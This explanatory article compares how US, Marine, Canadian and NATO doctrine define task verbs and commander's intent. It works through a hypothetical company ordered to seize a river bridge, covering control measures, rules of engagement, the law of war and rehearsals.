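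| **Clear** | Eliminate all enemy forces in an area | Remove enemy forces that could interfere with the mission, and eliminate organized resistance | Remove all enemy forces from a place |

The Marine and Canadian definitions of "seize" match word for word. Both probably come from FM 101-5-1, the US Army manual at the bottom of the Canadian ranking, since the Marines shared that manual with the Army. If so, the Marines and Canadians kept a definition that the US Army replaced. The Canadian wording of "secure" and "contain" more likely comes from the NATO glossary at the top of the ranking. The Canadian definition of "contain" has the same "or" as the US Army's 2013 version, so a Canadian company might still claim to have contained an enemy by making a noise on the near bank.

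If a Marine company ordered to seize the bridge at OAK found it empty, the company could search the bridge, take control of it and report it seized, because the Marine definition doesn't require overwhelming force. The definition also doesn't mention enemy fire, so a Marine commander could argue that the task was complete even while the machine gun on the ridge could still hit the bridge.

"Secure" causes more trouble because the definitions set different standards for failure. The Army counts any damage to the bridge as failure, while the Marines count only its destruction or loss, so a mortar hole in the roadway is not a failure for them if the bridge still stands in friendly hands. The Canadian standard is even easier to meet because the definition includes the words "as far as possible". A commander who placed troops sensibly and then lost the bridge to an unlucky shell could say that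 the company had done what the order required.

The services may also disagree about which task takes more time and resources. MSTP tells Marines that securing an area may take far less of both than seizing it, because seizing always includes clearing. That makes sense if the bridge is undefended, since Marines can secure it by walking onto it. For the Army, securing the OAK bridge until the last tank has crossed could take more soldiers than seizing it. A Marine planner who changed "seize" to "secure" might think the company could manage with less artillery, whereas an Army company given the same change would ask for more.

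### When the verb changes on the way down

Marine trainers at MSTP have seen that substitution happen by accident. In an example of what they often see, a task to "seize" in the order of a Marine expeditionary force, the largest Marine formation, became "secure" in the order of the division below it. MSTP lists this as a bad habit, along with using terms loosely and using words that doctrine doesn't define. It gives no count, so it isn't clear how common the problem is, but its staff watch many headquarters write orders and had no obvious reason to invent it.

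A subordinate's order can properly use a different verb from the higher unit's, as long as the subordinates' tasks together accomplish the higher unit's task. MSTP gives an example in which they may not. A Marine battalion has orders to seize Objective OAK and tells its only company there to secure it. The company takes the bridge but leaves an enemy squad in a warehouse at the edge of the objective, since securing doesn't require it to clear the area. The company reports success. The battalion has not yet seized OAK, but its commander may believe it has and report success to the next level up.

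In this example, the company could not have spotted the mistake from its own order, because "B Company secures the bridge" makes sense on its own. Someone has to compare the two orders, and a leader who knows the mission one or two levels up can do that.

When language is unclear, MSTP suggests that the commander explain the word ("By deny I mean...") or add a glossary to the order. This would help a company that works with allies. A one-line entry could tell B Company that "secure" in this order includes capturing the bridge. But MSTP suggests the glossary for terms that doctrine doesn't define, mainly words that express a purpose. "Seize" and "secure" are doctrinal terms, so a staff that followed the advice literally would leave them out. The glossary would also have to cover ordinary task verbs, at least when the readers come from more than one service or country. It still wouldn't stop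 a tired staff officer from typing the wrong verb.

### Whether the lists are too long

Some officers think the real problem is that armies define too many verbs. In *Befuckled, and other Mission Task Verbs*, the writer of The Regimental Rogue, a Canadian military history site, complains that simple missions to attack or defend have given way to long lists of options with reams of definitions. He says the definitions serve a highly detailed plan that somebody will have to amend as soon as the attack begins. He also says officers arrive at staff college expecting to learn tactics and have to struggle with semantics until the instructors are satisfied. The site also collects the students' parodies, including some from unofficial course newsletters.

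The Canadian staff college's directory from about 2005 took 93 pages to define 31 verbs, an average of three pages each, which is a lot for a tired officer to read.

The complaint is partly a joke, as is its account of history, which comes from Hollywood war films. Commanders in the world wars also issued detailed orders. The parodies suggest that students found the list tedious, but not that it made their plans worse. The directory was long mainly because its compilers gathered definitions from several sources, kept an older Canadian one where they had it, and added explanations. A condensed version on the forum gives most of the verbs a sentence or two each. With one agreed source, the directory could have been far shorter with the same verbs.

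The case for precise verbs is strongest where the choice of verb changes what a unit needs or does. MSTP gives the example of three verbs for protecting a larger force. A screening unit observes and reports, and fights only to protect itself. A guarding unit fights to gain time for the main force. A covering unit operates apart from the main force and engages the enemy before it can attack. If an order told B Company only to "protect" the crossing, its commander wouldn't know whether to send out a few lookouts or dig in the whole company. MSTP also says officers often misuse these three terms, so having precise verbs doesn't guarantee that they will choose the right one.

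A shorter list would also make some orders longer. Without "secure", the brigade would have to write that B Company must keep enemy troops, direct fire and observed shelling away from the bridge. The extra dozen or so words would mean the same to a soldier, a Marine and a Canadian. A defined verb saves those words only when both officers have learned the same definition, so the longer sentence is safer in a mixed force. Officers in the same battalion probably have learned the same definition, although one who trained before 2023 may remember a different definition of "contain".

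## How purpose and commander's intent fill the gaps in a task

A shared definition of "seize" is not enough for B Company's commander to work out what to do when the enemy blows up the bridge. The commander also needs the reasons for the task, which a US order gives in two places. The purpose is the reason for one unit's task, while the commander's intent covers the whole operation and every unit in it.

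### How purposes nest

Suppose the division is attacking a city, and B Company's brigade has to cross the river and block the highway on which the enemy's reserve would arrive. The brigade's staff has marked a junction on that highway, 15 kilometres beyond the river, as Objective PINE. The orders might then contain these tasks and purposes:

| Unit | Task | Purpose ("in order to ...") |
|---|---|---|
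| Brigade | Block the highway at Objective PINE by 1200 | keep the enemy's reserve out of the city |
| Battalion | Seize a crossing over the river by 0600 | let the brigade's tanks cross |
| B Company | Seize the bridge at Objective OAK by 0600 | let the brigade's tanks cross |
| C Company | Interdict Route RED until 0800, stopping all vehicles | keep enemy reinforcements away from B Company |
| 1st Platoon, B Company | Suppress the machine guns on the far bank | let 2nd Platoon get onto the bridge |

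Each purpose supports a task or purpose at a higher level. 1st Platoon and C Company both help B Company take the bridge, with C Company helping from further away. B Company has the battalion's main job, so its purpose is the same as the battalion's. The tanks have to cross because the brigade needs them to block the highway.

Officers call this arrangement nesting. In the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), the manual on command and control, each commander's intent nests within the intent of the commander two levels up. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), each level of a force likewise nests its activity under the level above. NATO concedes that this may cause tension in a multinational force, because commanders have to balance national requirements against those of the operation. For example, if 1st Platoon's national government had forbidden it to fire across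 the river, nobody would suppress the machine guns.

The purpose answers some of the questions that the verb "seizes" leaves open. B Company has to stay until the last tank is across, since the brigade wants all its tanks on the far bank. The company also has to be careful with artillery near the bridge, because the tanks can't cross if a stray shell destroys it.

But events can make the purpose obsolete as well as the task, as the military history magazine Armchair General points out. If the tanks are already crossing by a floating bridge downstream, for example, B Company could break off its attack, take the bridge at OAK anyway for the trucks that will follow, or march downstream to help guard the floating bridge. To choose, its commander has to know what the brigade wants to do after the crossing.

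### What a statement of intent contains

The U.S. Army defines the commander's intent as "a clear and concise expression" of the operation's purpose and the desired military end state. The intent should help subordinates achieve the results the commander wants without further orders, even when the operation doesn't go as planned. This definition comes from a 2019 manual that still appears to be in force, and War Room, an online journal of the U.S. Army War College, quoted from it in August 2025.

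Army commanders choose their own format, but the intent may include three things:

- **Purpose.** In an intent, this is the broader reason for the operation and its connection to what the higher commander is trying to do. It should not repeat the "why" of the mission statement.
- **Key tasks.** These are the significant activities that the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of ground. The commander doesn't assign them to a particular unit here, but subordinates may find implied tasks in them. Each key task has a purpose of its own.
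- **End state.** This is the set of conditions that the commander wants to exist when the operation ends. The commander may describe the friendly force in relation to the enemy, the terrain and civil considerations.

B Company's brigade commander might write:

> Our purpose is to keep the enemy's reserve out of the city until the division has taken it. We must get the tanks over the river before the reserve starts to move, keep one route across the river open so fuel trucks can follow them, and control the junction at PINE so nothing can drive past us. At the end, the brigade is at PINE with fuel for another day, the enemy's reserve is still east of PINE, and civilians can leave the city by the southern road.

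An older Army manual quoted by Armchair General gives three to five sentences as the typical length of a commander's intent. The U.S. Army now says that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and that soldiers two levels down should easily remember the intent. For a brigade's intent, that means the companies, so B Company's commander should be able to recall these sentences without notes. They also help the commander judge how much the bridge at OAK matters given the floating bridge. The brigade wants a route for fuel trucks, and enemy artillery may sink a floating bridge, so the bridge at OAK is still worth having, though perhaps not worth as much risk.

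NATO defines intent more loosely, as a statement of "what the force should do" and the conditions it should meet to succeed. It sets no fixed format either, but says an intent usually consists of a purpose and one or more objectives. An objective can be to seize a piece of terrain or neutralize an enemy force, so a NATO commander may put a task verb in the intent itself. NATO also wants the commander to state clearly how the operation will treat the protection of civilians, while the US Army lists civil considerations as only one of the things an end state may cover.

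### From Auftragstaktik to FM 100-5

Commanders explained their aims to subordinates long before orders had a standard heading for them. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant asked William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could. Grant left the method to Sherman, who replied six days later with a plan and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general.

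The US Army traces its current doctrine to Prussia rather than to Grant. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was certain to last beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders, covering the main objective and each unit's mission, and to leave the tactical details to subordinates. He thought a commander who kept intervening took over others' work and soon had more than he could do. The Germans wrote these ideas into their field regulations in 1888.

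The method's name, Auftragstaktik, means roughly "mission tactics". According to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), it gave German officers and sergeants a duty to do whatever they judged the situation required. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* cites the military writer Vandergriff, who considers Auftragstaktik more of a "cultural philosophy" than a doctrine. If he is right, an army can't acquire it just by adding a paragraph to its orders.

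The US Army had some of these ideas well before it used the German term for them. Major John Ryan, an armour officer who studied the subject in 1997, found the term "intentions" in the Army's first doctrinal manual, from 1905. In *Initiative and Intent*, he writes that the emphasis on statements of intent has risen and fallen with the Army's enthusiasm for decentralized command. In its 1941 regulations, the Army told officers to judge their decisions by whether they furthered the higher commander's intentions, and warned that it would censure inaction more severely than an error of judgement.

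The commander's intent regained prominence in 1982 with a new edition of FM 100-5, the Army's main operations manual. The edition introduced AirLand Battle, a doctrine that relied on subordinates who could act without waiting for orders. Officers soon disagreed about what the intent was and how to express it. *Comprehension or Confusion*, a study of intent in AirLand Battle by Coleman, a Marine major, examines the dispute.

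The Army now calls its approach mission command, which it defined in 2019 as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". NATO calls it a philosophy of command, in which commanders describe what to do but not necessarily how. Both expect commanders to accept some mistakes. Mission command requires more than an intent. Ryan argues that subordinates must also be willing and able to act, and have the authority to do so. A company commander who expects a reprimand for leaving the bridge may stay there, however clear the brigade's intent is.

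### Whether to include a method

Ryan distinguishes the *intent*, which is the overall aim of an operation, from the *intentions*, which are the plan for achieving it. The Army had blurred this distinction since 1905. Much of the argument about format is over whether the commander should include some of the plan in the intent.

The Marines changed which part of commander's intent was required. In the early 1990s, Ettore's *Commander's Intent Defined* reported a standard definition that the Marine Corps University had approved to end confusion among its schools. Commanders had to describe the end state and could add the purpose. By the time of the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* (2001), they had to state the purpose and could add the method and the end state.

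The US Army has gone back and forth on whether a commander's intent should include key tasks. Leakey (2015), who taught tactics at the Army's staff college, writes in *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent* that key tasks had too often grown into a "laundry list" of everything the commander thought necessary. He says that staffs couldn't tell which tasks were key, and that many read a long list as an instruction to adopt a particular plan. The Army removed key tasks from the intent in March 2010 and restored them in May 2012.

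| Date | Force | Contents of the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | US Marine Corps | End state; optionally the purpose, the enemy's intentions and the enemy's critical weakness |
| 2001 | US Marine Corps | Purpose; optionally the method and end state |
| 2010 | US Army | End state; optionally the purpose |
| 2012 | US Army | Broader purpose, key tasks and end state |
| 2019 | US Army | Purpose and end state by definition; key tasks may be included; format up to the commander |
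| 2025 | NATO | Usually purpose and objectives; no fixed format |

Downes (1993), in *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, argues against including a method in the commander's intent. Downes, a Marine captain, wanted the intent to describe what the commander means to do to the enemy and how the enemy should react. He imagines a commander who wants to force an enemy to move in a certain direction and has picked one of several ways to do it. Subordinates who know only the chosen way won't know what to do if it becomes impossible, but if they also know where the commander wants the enemy to go, they can think of another way.

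Downes blames commanders' practice of planning their own side's movements first and then writing an intent that fits the plan. He wants them to look at the map from the enemy's side, then write the intent, and then plan.

In *Commander's Intent*, US Army captain Joel Dotterer complains that company commanders observed at a training centre often issued lengthy guidance under the heading of intent. This guidance was hard to tell apart from the concept of operations, the paragraph that describes how the units will work together. Dotterer links this to poor performance in the exercises.

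Leakey thinks the Army overreacted in 2010, because without key tasks the intent gave subordinate commanders little or nothing to plan with. A commander's staff hear the planning guidance directly, but subordinate commanders start planning from a warning order, and the intent in it may be all they know of what the commander has in mind. He would replace the key tasks with a short "approach", a list of tasks or effects that each have a purpose or a level of importance. One of his examples is to control a border to dissuade the enemy from intervening and cut insurgents off from support.

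The two sides have different moments in mind. Knowing that the brigade means to use the existing bridge helps the battalion's staff when they start planning in the evening, because they needn't look for boats. If the bridge collapses before dawn, that information is useless to the company commander who sees it fall, and it might discourage a search for another crossing. A key task with a purpose is a reasonable compromise. "Keep one route across the river open so that fuel trucks can follow" gives the staff something to plan for and leaves the officer at the river free to choose the route. A commander could still write too many key tasks. Leakey and Downes both argue mainly from experience, and neither compares units that received a method with units that didn't.

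### Whether intent outranks the mission

Downes went further and argued that supporting the commander's intent, rather than accomplishing the mission, should be a Marine's most important objective. If Marines learn to put the mission first and the mission then stops making sense, only those clever enough to disobey and lucky enough to find another way to win will succeed.

Part of this disagreement is about what "mission" means. If it means only the task, Downes is surely right about a bridge that no longer exists. But a US mission statement also includes a purpose, and a company that gets the tanks across somewhere else has accomplished the more important half of its mission. Marine Corps University's *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent*, a lesson for planners, describes the intent as the most enduring part of the mission, so it is hard to treat intent and mission as opposed.

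The U.S. Army expects subordinates to follow their orders until they realize that the orders no longer suit the situation, because of enemy action, a new threat or an unusually good opportunity. It then requires them to use their initiative. An officer who took Downes's ranking literally might abandon an assigned task sooner, whenever anything else seemed to serve the intent better.

That would be risky at OAK. Suppose B Company discovers a ford at 0300, while the bridge is still standing, and its commander thinks the ford is a slightly better crossing. C Company is already on Route RED to protect the bridge, the artillery has planned its fire around the bridge, and the tank crews have marked the road to the bridge on their maps. Switching to the ford would disrupt all of this for a small gain. The Army lists river crossings among the operations that may need more centralized control because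 so many units must act together, though it still expects subordinates to deal with unexpected problems.

Marines were having a similar argument in the 1990s. *Is Mission Control the Weakness of Maneuver Warfare?* (Walters, 1995) says that several military thinkers had attacked the reliance on mission-type orders since the 1991 Gulf War, and that the Marine Corps Gazette had just run a debate about synchronization. NATO warns of a more immediate danger, that units acting on their own without a full picture of the situation may fire on their own side.

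### What B Company does when the bridge is gone

At 0440, the enemy blows up the bridge while B Company is still on the near bank. One of its patrols reports an undefended ford 2 km to the north. The enemy is jamming the radio, so the company commander cannot reach the battalion.

The US Army doesn't give a numbered procedure for this, but its advice on initiative amounts to five steps.

**1. Noticing that the task no longer fits.** B Company could still fight for both riverbanks and claim to have seized OAK, so the commander has to notice that success would now be pointless. A pointless task is easier to miss than an impossible one, especially for someone who has spent all night preparing for it.

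**2. The company commander recalls the purpose one and two levels up.** In *The Conduct of War*, the U.S. Marine Corps asks officers to think above their own level and act at their own level. The battalion wants the tanks across the river, and the brigade wants them at PINE by 1200. Any place where a tank can cross will therefore do. If the crossing takes two hours and the drive to PINE another two, the tanks can start crossing as late as 0800. This reasoning assumes that the company commander understood the brigade's intent correctly. Researchers have tested that assumption in experiments.

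**3. List actions that would serve those purposes.** B Company has at least four options:

- Take both banks at OAK so that engineers can repair the bridge. The company would have to fight, and the engineers might need most of the day.
- Move the whole company to the ford. It could be there by about 0540, but the defenders at OAK might notice and follow.
- Leave one platoon firing at OAK to hold the defenders' attention, and take the rest of the company to the ford.
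- Stay put until the radio works.

The third option looks best, if tanks can use the ford. The patrol crossed on foot and knows the water is shallow. It may not know whether the riverbed would support a tank or whether the far bank is too steep for one, so an engineer should go with the leading platoon.

**4. Check the limits and the effect on other units.** The U.S. Army wants the subordinate to consider whether the action would further the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. Ryan cites the management writer Peter Senge's warning that people who make decisions locally tend to overlook how those decisions affect everyone else. In this case, C Company is protecting the road to OAK, not the ford. Friendly artillery may have orders to shell any movement to the north. The ford may also lie beyond a boundary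 that B Company cannot cross without permission.

If there is time, the commander should try to describe the situation to the battalion and recommend a course of action. The Army says that subordinates must depart from their orders when they can't reach their commander or an opportunity is about to pass. If they are unsure whether to call or act, they should act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent.

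**5. Act and report.** The report matters more than usual because the purpose depends on another unit. The tanks are still driving towards OAK and will miss the ford unless someone tells the brigade about it. The commander could send a runner to the battalion and post soldiers on the road to redirect the tanks. The message might be: "Bridge down. Ford 2 km north, undefended. Moving there with two platoons. One platoon staying at OAK. Engineer checking ford for tanks."

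In effect, the company commander has written a new order with a different verb and place but the same purpose: "B Company secures the ford until the last tank has crossed, in order to let the brigade's tanks cross."

With another purpose, the right decision could have been the opposite:

| Purpose of seizing the bridge | Sensible action after the bridge is destroyed |
|---|---|
| Let the brigade's tanks cross | Secure the ford |
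| Stop the enemy from driving across the river | Guard the ford, since the enemy has closed the bridge |
| Let fuel trucks cross | Take both banks at OAK for the engineers, unless trucks can use the ford |
| Draw the enemy away from a crossing further south | Keep attacking at OAK |

### Where intent gives no answer

The brigade's intent includes getting both tanks and fuel trucks across, but it doesn't rank these aims, and B Company may have to choose between them at the ford. Tanks can probably get through the water, but fuel trucks may not. The company could hold the ford for the tanks or fight for the banks at OAK so that engineers can make a route for the trucks, but it may be too small to do both. The company commander can guess that the tanks come first, because the trucks are only there to supply them. Stating a level of importance, as Leakey suggests, would remove the guesswork,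 but a commander can only rank the aims in advance if they foresee a possible conflict.

The purpose can also be achieved without the end state. In the Marine Corps Association's sample intent, the purpose is to restore the border of the imaginary country of Blueland. In the end state, an enemy force called the Northern Operations Group is defeated and friendly troops are on the border. Suppose the enemy withdraws overnight. The border is restored, but the enemy hasn't been defeated. A Marine officer who catches the last few enemy vehicles on the Blueland side would have a reason to attack them and a reason to let them leave. The article advises commanders to explain terms such as "defeat", but its own example doesn't do so.

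Some statements are too general to rule anything out. Ettore gives "we will attack vigorously" as an example of a useless one, and Leakey asks whether any unit would "timidly" mass its effects on an objective. A broader purpose can also be too general. A reader who commented on Leakey's article supposed that the expanded purpose of the 1944 Normandy landings would have been to defeat the Nazi regime, restore international borders and deter aggression. He called this true but a "throw away line". A captain on the beach could have used it to justify almost any attack. The reader also wondered whether a company still intact after its task force was defeated would have to fight on until it was defeated too.

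The same reader suggested that a clear mission statement might be enough if the army also had standing orders for a whole campaign, such as to seek out the enemy, keep the population under control and obey the law of war. The U.S. Army's own example of initiative partly supports this. In July 1943, strong winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, where they were supposed to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they could find, cut communications and set up roadblocks. Some German reports put their strength at ten times the real figure. "Attack the nearest enemy" would have been enough guidance for much of what they did, but it would not have helped B Company choose between a bridge and a ford. The Army also picked the Sicily case because it turned out well.

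Two subordinates following the same intent can also make conflicting requests. A reader of Armchair General imagined two scout sergeants on opposite flanks of a battalion, each recommending that it shift towards his own side. At the river, C Company might find another ford 3 km to the south and ask for the tanks as well. Both company commanders would be acting within the intent, so the battalion or brigade commander would have to choose between them, which requires the radio contact that B Company had lost.

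The intent also doesn't specify how many casualties B Company should accept for the crossing. The company can work out that tanks that start crossing at 0900 will reach PINE too late, so it shouldn't accept heavy losses for a crossing at that hour. At 0700 there is still time, but the brigade commander hasn't told the company whether to accept ten casualties or sixty.

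## Limits and checks that accompany the task and its purpose

The order to seize the bridge at OAK so that the tanks can cross rules out very few ways of taking the bridge. B Company could attack from the north or the south, shell the far bank for an hour first, march through another battalion's positions to get there, or burn down the village beside the bridge. The purpose gives the company reason to avoid only methods that would wreck the bridge or take too long.

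Commanders rule out other methods elsewhere in the order, often with lines on a map. Most of these limits are control measures, which the U.S. Army uses to regulate forces and functions such as movement and artillery fire. A permissive control measure makes an action easier, while a restrictive one limits it. The Army tells commanders to set as few control measures as they can, and to keep a restrictive one only as long as it is necessary for the mission.

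Every control measure drawn on the map should have its own purpose, such as stopping friendly units from shooting each other, but the commander doesn't have to write that purpose down. The Army values these measures partly because they provide control "without requiring detailed explanation". An officer who finds a boundary in the way therefore has no "in order to" clause to reason from and can only guess its purpose.

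### Lines on the map

A **boundary** separates one unit's area from the next. Inside its own area, a unit may move and fight within the overall plan without close coordination with its neighbours, but it must coordinate with another unit before moving through that unit's area. A machine-gunner may fire across a boundary at a clearly identified enemy without asking, as long as no friendly troops are in danger, but mortar and artillery fire needs prior coordination. Elsewhere in the same manual, the U.S. Army requires coordination before a unit delivers any effects into another's area, so the machine-gun rule is presumably an exception.

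Staffs draw boundaries along features that soldiers can recognize, and try not to split responsibility for a road or a river. The boundary between B Company's battalion and the battalion to its north should therefore cross the river rather than follow it, so that one battalion is responsible for both banks at each crossing.

A **limit of advance** is a line that attacking troops may not pass, though they can shoot beyond it. Commanders usually put it far enough beyond the objective that the unit has room to defend what it has taken. Say the battalion draws B Company's limit along a railway embankment 400 metres past the bridge, and the enemy machine gun is on a ridge 900 metres past the bridge. To seize the bridge, the company has to stop that gun from hitting it. The company cannot send anyone up the ridge because of the limit, so it must fire on the gun with its own weapons or call for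 artillery.

If defenders run away, the verb "seizes" doesn't require B Company to chase them, and the limit forbids it to chase them past the embankment. The Army advises commanders not to set a limit of advance if they want a pursuit, because the limit prevents a unit from exploiting its success.

When two friendly forces are converging, their common commander can draw a **restrictive fire line** between them. Neither force may fire across the line, or let the effects of its fire cross it, without coordinating with the other. If one force is stationary, the line is usually closer to that force. For example, suppose C Company is ordered down Route RED to join B Company at the bridge. With the line close to B Company, C Company can fire without coordinating for most of the way. But if an enemy truck drives between the line and the bridge, C Company can't fire on it until it has coordinated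 with B Company.

**Engagement criteria** are the circumstances in which a unit opens fire. B Company's commander could tell a platoon hidden near the bridge to hold its fire until three enemy vehicles are on the approach road, so that nobody reveals the platoon's position by shooting at a lone scout car. The platoon may also have engagement priorities, which set the order in which it attacks targets, normally starting with the most dangerous.

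One open question about OAK was whether B Company could use artillery near the bridge. The battalion can answer it by setting a **restrictive fire area**, in which only certain kinds of fire are allowed. One of the Army's examples is a ban on unguided conventional munitions, and that ban would suit the bridge.

| Control measure | Effect on movement | Effect on fire |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Coordinate with the neighbour before crossing | Direct: allowed at a clearly identified enemy if no friendly troops are in danger. Indirect: coordinate first |
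| Limit of advance | Stop at the line | Allowed beyond the line |
| Restrictive fire line | None | Coordinate before firing across |
| Restrictive fire area | None | Coordinate before exceeding the stated restrictions |
| Engagement criteria | None | Open fire only in the stated circumstances |

### Defend, retain and bypass

Some verbs need an accompanying limit before a subordinate can tell what the order allows. For example, "retain" is a tactical mission task, while "defend" is a type of operation, which can also serve as the "what" of a mission statement.

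After the crossing, the battalion might give B Company a battle position (a defensive location facing a likely enemy route) on a low hill beside the road from the east. If the order is to defend the position, the U.S. Army gives the company commander the option of moving off it. If the order is to retain it, the commander has to know which conditions must exist before the company can leave.

If an enemy column started to work its way around a hill, a company defending the hill could pull back to a wood 500 metres behind it and fight from there. But if the company had orders to retain the hill until the last fuel truck had crossed the river, it would have to stay, even if the wood were a better place to fight. The condition can also be something other than a time or a friendly movement. For the disengagement line, a similar control measure, the Army suggests criteria such as the number of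 enemy vehicles, friendly losses or an enemy move towards the flank.

The Army says that a unit does not normally hold a battle position at all costs, and that the commander should state the conditions for leaving whichever verb the order uses. The choice of verb matters most when the commander forgets to state them, because a company commander ordered to "defend" can then decide when to leave, while one ordered to "retain" has an incomplete order and has to ask. Even a defending company can't go wherever it likes, since the higher unit controls movement outside the battle position.

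Bypassing is different because a company may want to do it on the way to another task. At 0330, B Company is marching to the river when its scouts find enemy soldiers in a farmhouse beside the track. Going around would save an hour but leave the enemy behind the company, near the road the tanks will use.

Commanders control this choice with bypass criteria, which limit the size of enemy force that a subordinate may bypass without approval. According to the Army, a senior commander does not normally delegate the authority to bypass below a battalion task force, which is a battalion with units of other kinds attached. These rules seem to let B Company bypass any force within the battalion's criteria and require it to ask about anything larger. If the limit is one squad, B Company can decide for itself whether to bypass nine soldiers in the farmhouse, but it must ask about thirty.

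The company must immediately report any enemy it bypasses, and normally has to keep them under observation until another unit takes over. If it can't avoid them completely, it can fix them with some of its soldiers and go around with the rest. Commanders generally don't attempt this if fixing the enemy would take more than a third of their combat power, which is one platoon in a company of three equal platoons.

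A commander can also remove the choice by assigning a "direction of attack", a set route that the unit may not leave and on which it normally may not bypass the enemy. An "axis of advance" is looser, giving only the general area through which most of the unit must move, and comes with bypass criteria.

### Rules of engagement and the law of war

A commander can move a boundary if the plan changes, but other limits apply whatever the plan is. Rules of engagement are directives stating when and how force may be used. They normally come from far above company level and cover the whole operation, so a company's order may refer to them without restating them. The law of war consists of the treaties and customs that bind all armed forces. It forbids attacks on civilians, as well as attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.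 Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what the law forbids.

The U.S. Army's coordinated fire line is a permissive control measure. Ground units may fire beyond it at any time without further coordination, within the boundaries of the headquarters that set it. The Army's entry on the line adds that units must still comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war, and that the line is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately". Units must therefore still decide whether a target is lawful before firing.

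An urgent purpose doesn't remove these limits either. An enemy artillery observer might be on the top floor of an apartment block overlooking the bridge, with families sheltering on the floors below. The tanks' crossing would be a good reason to deal with the observer, but it wouldn't make the families lawful targets. The company might have to blind the observer with smoke or use a sniper.

The company commander needs to know the purpose to apply the law properly, even though the purpose cannot override the law. Silencing the observer brings a larger military advantage just before the tanks cross than it would a day later, and the commander has to weigh that advantage against the expected harm.

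The battalion could also draw a no-fire area around the apartment block. The headquarters that sets a no-fire area can approve exceptions case by case, and troops attacked from inside one may fire back in self-defense at a positively identified enemy. Both exceptions lift only the no-fire area's restrictions, so anyone who uses them still has to follow the law of war.

Allied units may also have different rules of engagement, which the Army lists among the difficulties of multinational operations.

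### Confirmation briefs, backbriefs and rehearsals

A limit does not help if the company commander has misread the map. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, an Army office that collects observations from exercises and operations, describes five types of rehearsal. Two of them are really briefings by the subordinate.

The first is the confirmation brief, which a subordinate leader gives immediately after receiving an order. The leader explains their understanding of the commander's intent, their own task and purpose, and how their unit's mission relates to those of other units. In the OAK example, the battalion issues its order at about 0040, so B Company's commander would give this brief a few minutes later.

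A confirmation brief can catch a missed purpose or the wrong bridge, but it is less likely to catch that two officers define a word differently. If the battalion commander says "secure" in the Army's sense and a Marine repeats the sentence word for word, they will appear to agree. The commander would learn more by asking who will capture the bridge.

The backbrief comes later, when the subordinate can explain how they plan to carry out the order. B Company had no plan at 0045. At 0130, its commander might describe a plan to shell the far bank for ten minutes and approach by a track to the north. The battalion commander could then object that the shelling might destroy the bridge, or that the track crosses a boundary. Even a good backbrief doesn't prove that the two officers agree, since the researcher Lawrence Shattuck found that some mismatches remained after a backbrief.

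Both briefings concentrate on one unit's part in the operation, while at a combined arms rehearsal the commanders and staff go through the whole operation together. Fawley (2025) writes in *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* that this rehearsal coordinates the units and ensures that everyone understands the details and their own responsibilities. The U.S. Army also wants staffs to use the rehearsal for a linkup, in which two friendly forces meet, to make sure the control measures work.

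A rehearsal could expose a fault in the OAK plan that neither briefing would reveal. C Company has orders to stop traffic on Route RED until 0800, which is late enough if the tanks start crossing at 0600 and need two hours. If B Company takes the bridge an hour late, the tanks will be crossing until 0900, and enemy reinforcements will have had an hour to drive down an open road. B Company's commander has no reason to mention C Company's finishing time in a backbrief, and C Company's commander may not know how long the tanks need. In a rehearsal, someone could ask what happens if B Company doesn't take the bridge until 0700.

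Units often fail to ask that question. In observations from 2001, the Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that companies often skipped the rehearsal for lack of time or just briefed the plan again. The rehearsal for a whole battalion task force was often no more than a briefing by the commander or the operations officer. In most rehearsals the imaginary enemy did exactly what the planners wanted, and units seldom rehearsed contingencies or losses. These observations are old and include no figures, but the shortage of time is easy to understand. The center's *Rehearsal Scripts* calls for subordinates to have time to finish their own planning before the higher unit's rehearsal, so that they can bring up problems they have found in that unit's order. B Company issues its order at about 0227. If the battalion then held a 45-minute rehearsal, the company commander would be away for about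 a fifth of the time left before the deadline.

Fawley, an Army lieutenant colonel, draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage of time. His article describes the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which holds more than 24 combined arms rehearsals a year and considers them the most important part of planning and preparing for an operation. The regiment has little time to plan, so it concentrates on the rehearsal to make up for incomplete or rushed orders. This is one regiment's experience, and a unit that rehearses every two weeks is probably much better at it than most. Still, if the written order is likely to have gaps, it makes sense to spend some of the remaining time looking for them with the people who will have to fill them.

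### When the ford is in another battalion's area

With the bridge at OAK destroyed and the radio jammed, B Company's commander was considering the ford 2 km to the north. One step in resolving such a gap is to check the order's limits. The ford is beyond one of them, a boundary along a line of electricity pylons 1 km north of the bridge, which puts it in the next battalion's area. The patrol that found the ford must have arranged its visit beforehand or strayed over the boundary in the dark.

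B Company can, on its own, keep firing at the defenders of OAK, move soldiers up to the pylons and watch the country beyond. It can also fire machine guns across the boundary at a clearly identified enemy, but only if no friendly troops are in danger, and at night the company may not know where its neighbours are.

B Company has to coordinate with the northern battalion before crossing the pylons or firing mortars beyond them, because that battalion may have mined the track to the ford, or its soldiers may be ready to shoot at anyone who comes down it. An officer will have to go in person. Staffs can plan for this by marking a coordination point where adjacent units can meet, so if there is one on the pylon line, the officer knows where to go.

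The northern battalion might also offer to secure the ford itself. Its soldiers know the ground, and the purpose is to get the tanks across the river, whichever company secures the ford.

Some actions need a higher commander's approval. The U.S. Army requires it when a unit in contact with the enemy chooses an action that:

- needs additional resources
- is not within the commander's intent
- sets conditions for the higher unit to continue
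- changes the higher unit's scheme of manoeuvre, meaning its plan for moving and fighting

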